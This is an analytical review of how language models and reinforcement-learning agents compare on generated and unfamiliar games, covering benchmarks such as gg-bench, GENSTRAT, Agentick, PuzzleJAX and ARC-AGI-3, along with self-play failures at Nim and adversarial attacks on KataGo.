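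### Do better models write harder games?

Verma and colleagues expect stronger models to write harder games. Their evidence is that only 10 of the 1,000 games written by GPT-4o survived filtering, compared with 126 of o1's. If they are right, researchers could rerun the pipeline with a newer model whenever the current games became too easy.

The surviving games were also much less varied. Eight of the ten were tic-tac-toe or something close to it, despite the instruction to avoid that game, and the other two were contests to reach a target total. Quantum Duel, Dominion Duel and Cosmic Match, for example, are all races to put three marks in a row on a three-by-three grid. The pipeline may have contributed to this, because the request for code included a complete tic-tac-toe program as an example. GPT-4o could adapt that program with few changes, while its more ambitious games were more likely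 to have bugs.

This is good evidence that o1 was better at producing games that were usable and different from one another. The games were also cheap, at about $9 in writing costs for each one that survived. The evidence about difficulty is weaker, because the filters select for working code and for a large gap between two checkpoints. To show that o1's games are harder, Verma and colleagues would have needed to give the same players both sets of games and compare their win rates. Two models are also too few to support their claim that model scale is "proportional to" the games' difficulty and quality, and these two differ in more than size, since o1 reasons before it answers.

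The win rate depends on the opponent as well as the game. If a stronger model wrote a game too complicated for PPO to learn in a million steps, the trained agent would play badly, and a language model might win the harder game more easily. Verma and colleagues expect RL methods to improve too, but they suggest having language models play one another if training the agents becomes a bottleneck.

Developers can also train models on generated games, so a high score on a new game may again reflect practice on similar ones. Li and colleagues generated 26 new games and hundreds of variants as training material. They had a larger model play the games against itself, trained the small Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate it, and then trained the small model further through self-play. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks, none of which tested game playing, rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after the imitation stage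 and to 64.9 after self-play. Most of the first gain probably came from learning from the larger model, since imitating that model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems instead raised the score to 60.8.

### Tests of later models

Nobody appears to have published gg-bench scores for any model newer than those in the table, so it is unknown how the leading models of December 2026 would fare against the same agents. The nearest evidence comes from a test with different games and opponents, which *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes as most closely related to gg-bench.

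The games resemble poker. A conventional program assembles each one from tested parts, such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a card, and writes the rulebook from the same parts. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king, so a player who relies on ordinary poker habits would misjudge the kings.

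Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games from 2,000 that passed their checks and had twelve models play one another in more than 40,000 matches. GPT-6 Astra won the most chips on average, although its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. LLaMA-3.3-70B came last by a wide margin. It is the only one of the twelve that also played gg-bench, where it again had the lowest score.

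No trained RL agent took part, but for 27 of the games the researchers could calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A player who alternates between the two sides of an equilibrium can't lose on average against any opponent, so the best an opponent can do is break even. The five leading models in this part of the test roughly broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal (95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a best possible action against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions.

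This is a much stronger result than o1's in gg-bench, but the two are not directly comparable, because a model can break even against an equilibrium by avoiding bad moves, whereas in gg-bench it has to win. Shadarevian and colleagues ran a test closer to gg-bench's by having models play against fixed strategies that other models had written as programs. In five games where they could calculate the best possible reply, they scored each player from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. Without being told the opponent's strategy, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Both scored about 1 when the prompt included the strategy, so their lower scores came from having to guess it.

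*GENSTRAT* also supports the idea of a renewable test better than gg-bench does. Shadarevian and colleagues used the models' results on the 50 games to predict their ranking on ten newly generated ones, and the predicted and actual rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96). They can also measure a game's complexity before any language model plays it. On the eight games in which the best move depends most on how the rest of the deal unfolds, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 chips per game, compared with 3.3 over all 50. Larger stakes in some of the complex games may explain part of the increase. The most complex games are too large to solve exactly on one machine, so the researchers could rank the models on those games only by having them play one another.

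## Is a trained reinforcement-learning agent a fair measure?

A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the player. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 at Connect Four against two programs. Each model won all ten games against a program that moved at random, but won none of its ten against a Monte Carlo tree search that ran 5,000 simulations per move. Either result alone would be misleading about how well the models play.

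A trained agent usually falls between those two programs, and the tester may not know where. Its strength varies from game to game. It can also try out moves on an exact copy of the game, has had up to a million timesteps of practice, and may have weaknesses that a player can exploit without understanding the game. Each of these makes it harder to judge a model's reasoning from a win or a loss against the agent.

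### Strength that varies from game to game

The opponents in gg-bench may be checkpoints from different stages of a training run, and even equal training wouldn't make them equally good. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares PPO agents with players that use heuristics, or rules of thumb. Without search, the PPO agent scored 60% against the heuristic player in checkers and 0.8% in chess. With search, it scored at most 0.2% against the chess engine Stockfish and 2.7% against Egaroucid, an Othello engine. Heuristics with the same amount of search scored between 32% and 41% against Egaroucid, so that engine could be beaten. A language model could therefore beat a PPO agent like this one and still be a poor player.

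A trained agent can play well on one board and poorly on a slightly different one. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Chomp, in which each player picks a square on a grid and removes it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the agent found the right move whenever it could force a win. On a 9×10 board only 61% of its moves were right, and on a 10×11 board 47%. Square boards are easy to win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent, but this strategy relies on a symmetry that an extra column destroys.

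### Why self-play can fail at Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available, unlike in chess. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), later published in the journal *Machine Learning*, examines why AlphaZero's training method fails at Nim. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* drew attention to this research in March 2026.

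Nim has a complete solution, the exclusive-or rule. Write each pile as a sum of 4s, 2s and 1s, and count how often each number appears. The player to move can force a win if any count is odd, and does so by making every count even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the counts are:

| Pile | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the count of 2s is odd, and taking two from the pile of 3 makes it even, leaving piles of 1, 4 and 5. No other move works, because the pile of 4 would have to grow to 6 or the pile of 5 to 7. The opponent's next move changes a single pile, so it must make at least one count odd, and the first player can always make every count even again. For example, if the opponent removes the whole pile of 5, the first player takes three from the pile of 4, leaving two piles of 1. The opponent must take one of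 these, and the first player takes the other to win.

A neural network has trouble learning this rule because partial information is useless. Someone who sees most of a chessboard can make a decent guess about who is winning, but in Nim, hiding one pile can make it impossible to tell from the rest. Self-play adds a second problem because the network learns to evaluate positions from the results of games in which both sides make mistakes, so it often learns that a winning position is lost. These errors then misdirect the tree search that is supposed to find better moves for it to learn from.

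Zhou and Riis trained agents on boards with five, six and seven piles. The five-pile board had piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, and the larger boards added piles of 11 and 13. With five piles, the network eventually told winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was a little over 60% with six piles and no better than chance with seven. In one five-pile position (1, 3, 5, 5 and 9), the only winning move is to take seven from the largest pile, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

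Two further experiments suggest that the obstacle is the rule itself. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored each position separately, the five-pile agent picked the best move about twice as often. They also changed the game so that each player owned certain piles. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, and the agent learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis did not try every kind of network or setting, so they don't claim to have shown that self-play can never master Nim.

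One possible remedy, described in Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. In Chomp, however, Kong and colleagues found that agents given several recent positions did worse on both rectangular boards. Adding a solver's answers to the training worked much better, and the agent then played all 60 test games on the 10×11 board perfectly. But a tester who has a solver can use it as the opponent instead of training an agent.

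### What this means for gg-bench

Number games are the largest group in gg-bench, and some, such as Reach 27, are impartial. Some games in other groups are impartial too, such as Isolation, a board game in which players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Players can't claim a square next to a claimed one, and a player with no move loses. The first player can win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side.

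The Nim results don't show that gg-bench's agents play these games badly. Reach 27 has only 28 possible totals, compared with 3,840 positions in five-pile Nim, so an agent could memorise what to do at each total. Prime Claim, another number game, doesn't depend on the exclusive-or rule. But games this small are easy to solve exactly, so Verma and colleagues could have checked how often their agents played the right move.

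In at least one number game, Divide and Conquer, skill may not affect who wins. The player who reduces the shared number to 1 wins. If each turn removes a single prime factor, a game that starts from 60 (2 × 2 × 3 × 5) always lasts four turns, so the second player wins whatever moves the players make. The game still passed the filter for beatable opponents, perhaps by luck or because the losing checkpoint made illegal moves.

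Language models may also know the theory of Nim from their training text. In Rada and Lisý's tests, the three models that could not win at Connect Four played Nim perfectly from starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Such a model could beat an agent that had failed to learn the exclusive-or rule just by remembering that rule.

Disguising the game doesn't fully prevent this. Rada and Lisý turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players claim numbers from 1 to 9 and win by holding three that add up to 15. The small model GPT-5 nano named tic-tac-toe in 93% of its reasoning summaries for this version. When they added five to every number, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only 26% of its summaries, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. A model can evidently play well without naming the game, although it may recognise the game without mentioning it.

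### Beating a Go program without playing Go well

Strong agents have weaknesses too. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by self-play and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture.

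The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker. Human experts have also learned the attacker's strategy and used it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

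KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
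| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The 91% came from a new attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The other attackers in the table used variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different kind of network, and the ring attack beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

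A language model is unlikely to find such a trick in gg-bench, where it plays 30 matches per game and knows nothing about the agent. But gg-bench's agents are much weaker than KataGo and have only faced random moves and their own earlier versions. A strange, bad move could put an agent in a position it has never learned to handle. Verma and colleagues have also published their games and code, so a developer could train a model to beat these agents. Testers could check for this by having the model play other opponents. If it beats the agent but loses to players that the agent beats, it has probably found a weakness in the agent.

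### Simulation and practice

A gg-bench agent's search runs on the game's own code, whereas a language model has to work out the results of moves from the rulebook. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) gives some idea of how much this difference matters. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, contains 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model's side can force checkmate. Twelve models made 8,568 attempts against Pikafish, a strong engine, and in half of them the models could try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board.

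Even with that help, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won only 22.1% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 came second with 9.0%. The tool checked whether moves were legal, but the model had to guess the engine's replies, and it guessed wrong in 49% of the cases that Chai and colleagues could compare. They also retested the two leading models on endgames that each had already solved. Without the tools and the updated view of the board, Gemini's win rate fell from 48% to 42% and GPT-5.5's from 40% to 38%. So a simulator of this kind doesn't make up for weak planning, although one that searched for the opponent's best replies might help more.

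Every endgame in XiangqiBench is winnable, so a model that fails must have made a mistake, whereas a loss in gg-bench doesn't prove that. But Chinese chess is centuries old and the endgames come from classical books, so XiangqiBench tests planning in a known game. The twelve models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or later models.

Practice is harder to equalise. A full game of Prime Claim takes 25 moves, so an opponent trained for 250,000 to a million timesteps has played roughly 10,000 to 40,000 games. The language model has no record of any earlier match. When Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its past games and the general lessons it had drawn from them, it played tic-tac-toe better against a perfect opponent. A tester could let a model practise this way and count only its later matches, but the result would then reflect how well the model learns as well as how well it reasons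 from the rules.

### Other ways to measure play

If a game has a solver, the tester can compare each move with perfect play, so the score doesn't depend on the opponent's weaknesses. This works only for fairly small games, and the share of correct moves can overstate how well a model plays. In XiangqiBench, models chose the engine's preferred first move in 26% of attempts with the simulator, but won only 14% of those attempts. A typical endgame there needs five accurate moves, so a model that found each one 80% of the time would win only about a third of its attempts if any mistake ruled out a win.

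Some testers instead place a model's result on a scale from random play to the best program available, as *Agentick* (2026) does with its "oracle-normalised score". This makes scores from easy and hard games more comparable. However, the oracle isn't always optimal, so a model can score above the supposed maximum, and a weak oracle makes every model look better.

People playing for the first time are the most natural comparison for a test of general reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 uses them to judge how efficiently a model plays. Recruiting people costs more than running programs, and gg-bench has no human results. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to such results, covering 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people read the rules and judged how each game would turn out, or how much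 fun it would be, without playing it. The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games.

| Who made the prediction | Predictions close to the result of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 88% |
| o3 | 83% |
| o1 | 72% |
| People | 69% |
| Simulated random play | 57% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, answering directly | 47% |

o1 won only 36% of its gg-bench matches, but its predictions here were about as accurate as people's. This suggests that a model can understand unfamiliar rules roughly as well as people do and still have a low win rate against gg-bench's agents. It doesn't show that people would also lose to those agents, because the games are different and predicting a result is easier than achieving it. The standard of comparison can also change which model looks better. GPT-5 came closer than o3 to perfect play, but o3's predictions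 were more like people's.

Models can also play each other, which needs no solver, volunteers or training, but the scores are then only relative. In the poker-like games of Shadarevian and colleagues, the strengths of the twelve models add up to zero by definition, so a model's score partly depends on which others took part. Ranking the models by matches won instead of chips also changed the order somewhat. And if every model misses the same good strategy, the ranking won't show it.

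### The case for trained opponents

A newly generated game has no experts, and most new games are too large to solve. Training an agent requires only the game's code, and the agent can play thousands of matches with little compute. Verma and colleagues also point out that testers can make gg-bench harder or easier by choosing a different checkpoint of the agent.

Plain tree search is even more adjustable, and it needs no training. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) describes a set of opponents ranging from random play to tree searches with 5, 10, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 simulations. *Ludax* (2025), a language for describing board games, comes with a tree-search player that can play any game written in it. The paper measures a game's depth by how often a search with 100 simulations beats one with 50. If doubling the simulations makes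 no difference, the game may be too simple to reward skill, or too hard for either search to play well.

A series of opponents like this would improve on gg-bench's single agent. A tester could report how much search an opponent needs to score evenly with the model, instead of a win rate. For the models in Rada and Lisý's Connect Four games, that amount is somewhere between zero and 5,000 simulations. The tester would still have to interpret the figure separately for each game, since 1,000 simulations are enough for strong play in tic-tac-toe but cover very little of a large game.

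## Which kind of system does better at the same unfamiliar games?

In gg-bench, the trained agent is the opponent, so any weakness in the agent raises the language model's win rate. Testers can avoid this by giving both kinds of system the same single-player games and scoring each separately. The systems may still differ in how much practice they have had, what information they receive and how much computation they use, and these differences explain much of the results.

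### People, RL and a program that forms theories

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, compared people with RL systems on 90 arcade-style games. They took 17 games from an existing competition, designed ten more in the same style, and made the rest by changing the objects, rules or conditions for winning. Each game has four to six levels. Three hundred people played six games each, told only which keys they could use and that they should try to figure out how each game worked. Every object appeared as a plain block of colour, so nobody could recognise a key or a door by its shape.

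The main RL system, DDQN, learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It started with no knowledge of games and had a million steps in each game. Tsividis and colleagues also built EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which tries to work out a game's rules and then plans with them, an approach they call theory-based reinforcement learning.

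EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and any collisions between them. For a game with ten types of object, it can express more than 10^37 different sets of rules. It scores a set of rules with Bayes' rule:

P(rules | events) ∝ P(events | rules) × P(rules)

All sets of rules start out equally likely, so the probability of each one depends on how well it predicts the events so far. If a blue block disappears when the player's character touches it, any set of rules that makes blue blocks solid walls loses its probability. EMPA uses the most probable rules as a simulator and searches for a sequence of actions that wins. To learn more about a game, it also plans routes that bring together types of object it has never seen touch.

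Tsividis and colleagues plotted the number of levels each player had won against the number of steps taken. People's curves usually climb within a few hundred steps, and EMPA's look much the same. DDQN's curves are mostly flat on that scale.

| Game | People and EMPA | DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bait (push boxes into holes to reach a key) | EMPA kept pace with the median person and won all five levels in under 1,000 steps | Two levels after 250,000 steps, and no more within a million |
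| Zelda (fetch a key while avoiding monsters) | Both could win every level within 500 steps | Four levels after 100,000 steps, and never the fifth |
| Butterflies (catch the butterflies before they touch every cocoon) | EMPA matched the best people and won all five levels within 1,000 steps | Four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, and never the fifth |

To compare players across games, they used a measure of learning efficiency:

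efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player that wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one that needs 100,000 steps scores a hundredth of that. The number of levels completed counts twice, so a player that wins half as many levels in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the score.

On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a more advanced relative of DDQN, did no better on average. People generally finished within 1,000 actions, when both RL systems were still exploring at random. DDQN also ran into deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, compared with a handful of times for people.

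Tsividis and colleagues say they included deep RL to show how much prior knowledge helps, and EMPA had a lot of it. Its rules come from a subset of the language the games are written in, so it started with the assumptions that events happen when objects touch and that a game ends when some type of object runs out. This knowledge was not enough on its own. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves or weakened its planner, it failed about as often as DDQN. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in games that fit its assumptions less well.

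### Agentick: PPO and language models on the same tasks

Language models bring prior knowledge of another kind, which they have learned from text. *Agentick* compares them with PPO on 37 small grid-based tasks, such as mazes, sliding puzzles and herding sheep into a pen. Each task comes in four levels of difficulty, and a generator produces a new layout for every episode. Every agent plays the same 25 layouts for each of the 148 combinations of task and difficulty, or 3,700 episodes in all. Its score for a combination is

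(agent's reward − random player's reward) / (oracle's reward − random player's reward)

where the oracle is a program written for that particular task. If random play earns 0.2, the oracle 1.0 and the agent 0.6, the agent's oracle-normalised score is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

The players had very different preparation.

| | PPO | GPT-5 mini | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2 million steps for each of 148 separate policies, 296 million in all | None on these tasks | 250,000 examples of the oracles' moves |
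| What it sees | The last four frames as small grey images | A description of the task and a text map of the current position | The same as GPT-5 mini |
| Computation per move | One pass through a network | A few sentences of reasoning, with a limit of 100 tokens | One number, with no reasoning |
| Overall score | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.447 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, so 100 tokens is a short paragraph. Training all the PPO policies took about 150 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), while running GPT-5 mini through the test cost about $180.

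The fine-tuned model clearly scores highest, but PPO and GPT-5 mini score about the same. GPT-5 mini's score is well within PPO's 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.37. The overall score averages six skill categories, so the three generalisation tasks together count as much as the nine planning tasks. If every task counted equally, PPO would score about 0.295 and GPT-5 mini about 0.301.

Which of the two does better also depends on difficulty. PPO succeeded more often than GPT-5 mini in easy episodes (61% against 49%) but less often at the expert level (10% against 19%). Each difficulty had its own PPO policy, so PPO did worse at the expert level because it learned less there, not because it failed to transfer what it had learned in the easy version. More training would probably not have changed this quickly. In periodic tests, PPO's average success rate rose from 24% after 500,000 steps to 33% after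 a million, but only from 38% to 39% over the last 500,000 steps.

### Why the leader changes with the skill

The scores by category show what each kind of preparation was good for.

| Skill | PPO | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.250 | 0.456 | 0.223 | 0.568 |
| Planning | 0.402 | 0.334 | 0.313 | 0.557 |
| Reasoning | 0.191 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.445 |
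| Memory | 0.283 | 0.348 | 0.248 | 0.413 |
| Generalisation | 0.163 | 0.437 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Multi-agent | 0.432 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.348 |

PPO's best category is the multi-agent tasks, in which a player chases, avoids or cooperates with other characters. Those characters follow scripts, so an agent that meets them thousands of times can learn how they behave. PPO's four frames also show which way things are moving, whereas the language models saw only the current position. The extra frames can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 0.134 to 0.348 without giving it any earlier frames, so practice evidently matters a good deal too.

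In the generalisation tasks, the player has to infer a rule from demonstrations, get through a maze that keeps changing, or cope with unreliable observations. Practice on earlier layouts is less useful when the rule changes. PPO did badly, and training Qwen on a quarter of a million expert moves barely helped. GPT-5 mini did best without any practice, as one would expect from a more general player, but this result rests on only three tasks.

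Both language models outscored PPO in the memory category, even though neither had any record of its earlier turns. They must have earned those points without remembering anything, so the category is a poor measure of memory.

The reasoning scores probably understate what the language models can do. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never succeeded at the hard versions of five reasoning tasks, including Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. *Agentick* suggests that prompting alone can't produce the systematic search these tasks need, but the harness left no room for one. Its instructions called for two to four sentences of reasoning, and it kept no notes between turns. Even brief reasoning raised the original Qwen model's score to 0.228, from 0.023 when it had to answer at once.

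PPO also had help, from small rewards for progress in addition to the final reward for success. After 500,000 steps of practice, it scored 0.226 with these extra rewards and 0.074 without them. The extra rewards gave PPO information about the task, much as the written description did for the language models.

To limit costs, the researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rather than the same companies' stronger flagship models. They also did not test any model that works from images, so PPO and the language models received the tasks in different forms.

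Results from the exploration game Craftax suggest that both omissions could matter a lot. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the game in three formats. The model averaged 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of symbols, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's own text description. At the highest reasoning setting, its average with the symbols rose to 15.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% at that setting, although it played only one episode. A flagship model with more room to reason might therefore finish well ahead of PPO on Agentick, but results from another game can't show by how much.

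### Written rules and simple search

A player can also do well by trying a huge number of moves. In *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) compared tree search, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and language models on about a dozen human-designed puzzle games. In most of them, the player moves around a grid, pushing or arranging objects. The search program could examine up to a million positions on a copy of the game. PPO trained for 5 million steps and earned reward for getting closer to the winning condition. The language models received the game's rules and current layout as text, but no record of their earlier moves, and had 100 moves to solve a level.

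Breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on, solved all the levels in half of the games. Overall, it outperformed both PPO and the language models. It struggled in games such as Zen Puzzle Garden, where the player can change nearly any square and the number of possible positions grows very quickly.

PPO's failures often came from its reward. In Atlas Shrank, the player has to carry boulders to build a staircase to a door. PPO got as close to the door as it could by standing directly underneath it, and random exploration almost never led it away again. It did better in games with short solutions, which random moves are more likely to find.

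The language models did well in a few games and very badly in the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini won every attempt at Slidings, in which the player slides boulders onto targets. No model won the Multi-Word Dictionary Game, in which the player must spell "cat" or "act" by pushing and pulling letters. The models certainly knew the words, so they must have misunderstood the rules or planned badly. Earle and colleagues note that the results need updating with newer models, and that a memory or an undo button might have helped.

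Search succeeds at these games, and if a program can win by trying positions more or less blindly, winning is not good evidence of insight. People can't examine a million positions, so the number of positions a player had to try is more informative than whether it won.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models, search programs and RL agents on games from the same collection that Tsividis and colleagues had used for many of theirs. The language models received the rules in plain English, advice on strategy and a text map, but had no memory of earlier turns. The table shows how often some of these players won each of six games.

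| Player | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Real Sokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS (tree search) | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| PPO | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| DQN | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

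The best language model beat both RL agents in most of these games and came second overall, behind search. It had an advantage, since Sokoban and Zelda are famous and the prompt explained how to play. But familiarity and instructions don't fully explain its results, because GPT-4o-mini had the same help and won almost nothing. Over all 118 games in the benchmark, it won about 10% of the time. It won 80% of its attempts at Butterflies, 12.5% at Bait and none at Zelda. People in the 2021 experiment had learned all three games without instructions.

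### A contest without instructions

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a 30-day contest with six early games from ARC-AGI-3. Developers could practise on three, while the other three stayed private for the final scoring. The games came without written instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the results. Scores depend on how few actions an entry needed compared with people.

| Entry | Main method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
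|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small neural network trained by RL | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a specialised programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited positions, with a small neural network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model (often crashed) | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |

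StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won. Its network learns to predict which actions will change the screen, so it can stop wasting moves on the others. This doesn't require identifying the goal. In one public game, it clicked nearly 350 times without effect, then learned which parts of the screen responded and concentrated on those. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, StochasticGoose and the runner-up, Blind Squirrel, explored as widely as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

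The RL entry StochasticGoose outscored the language-model entries, but they used far fewer actions per completed level. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions for every level it completed, including those it spent on levels it never finished. Fluxonian used about 2,400 and Play Zero Agent about 1,400. Fluxonian completed fewer than a third as many levels as StochasticGoose but earned almost two-thirds of its score. The contest had few games and the entries were unevenly engineered, so it is weak evidence of which approach is better in principle.

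ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search and set out to make later ones harder to solve that way. The 12.58% therefore can't be compared directly with scores on the full benchmark, where ARC Prize reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness. Tufa Labs has also changed its approach. Its 2026 successor to StochasticGoose, The Duck, runs a language model with 27 billion parameters and lets it write code, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*.

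The full benchmark's contest also allows far less computation than tests of commercial models do. A November 2026 entry described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on the hidden games with one GPU and nine hours to play them all.

### Language models that practise on games

Developers can also use RL to train a language model on games. If the practice teaches general skills, the model should improve at games it has not practised and at problems that aren't games.

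In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) created ViGaL by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads text and images, on two games. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves for a snake competing with another snake. In Rotation, it had to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A PPO agent played the Snake games that supplied the training positions, so a dedicated RL system helped to train the language model.

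They then tested ViGaL on seven Atari games that were not part of this training. Its total reward was 2,251, compared with 1,253 for the original model. The total is misleading because some games award far more points than others, and 700 of the 998 extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man alone. ViGaL did better in five games, though only slightly in some. It scored the same in Pong and fell from 9 points to none in Breakout. Atari games are decades old, so the original model's training data probably included text about them.

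The results outside games are more carefully controlled. After training on Snake alone, the model's average on three groups of visual problems rose from 49.1% to 62.3%. The same training with random answers in place of the correct moves raised the average only to 49.4%, so the content of the game mattered. Training the model to copy the correct answers without RL lowered the average to 47.2%. Most of the gain came from arithmetic questions about pictures of coloured blocks, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 82.6%. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by less than two points.

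In GlyphBench, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games at once, with an average of about a thousand plays per game. On new layouts of the same games, its average reward rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. This shows that one model can learn many games together, whereas Agentick used separate PPO policies. It doesn't show that the model got better at learning new games, but a tester could check this with the other 203 of GlyphBench's 303 standard tasks.

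The training also raised the model's accuracy on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds from 56.0% to 63.5%. Models trained the same way on mathematics and on programming reached 62.3% and 59.0%. The lead over the mathematics-trained model is small but probably real (95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points). Two harder tests, of competition mathematics and software repair, were inconclusive.

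The GameSmith team, Li and colleagues, found that their gains on reasoning benchmarks came mostly from imitating a stronger model's play. They also found that a wider variety of games helped. With the amount of training data held constant, a model that imitated play from 23 families of games averaged 63.5% on the benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for one that imitated play from four. The benefit also depended on the model. Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the four they tried, scored 5.8 points higher when trained on ordinary reasoning problems than when trained on games.

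In one of their controls, Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the stronger model's moves without the reasoning behind them, and its average on the benchmarks fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. In Agentick, a related model learned from moves alone and became the best player in the comparison. Copying moves can evidently make a model much better at particular games, but it can also damage its reasoning elsewhere, which a tester would miss by looking only at game scores.

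### Are these still two kinds of system?

The fine-tuned Qwen model in Agentick is a language model, but it plays much like a dedicated system. It was trained on 250,000 expert moves from the test's own tasks, and reasoning before each move no longer helped it (it scored 0.444 with reasoning and 0.447 without). It gained least in the generalisation tasks, where its training was least relevant. StochasticGoose is an RL system, but it learned the private games while playing them, as a person would on a first attempt. EMPA learns without a neural network or a text corpus, and has more information about the structure of its games than the other two systems.

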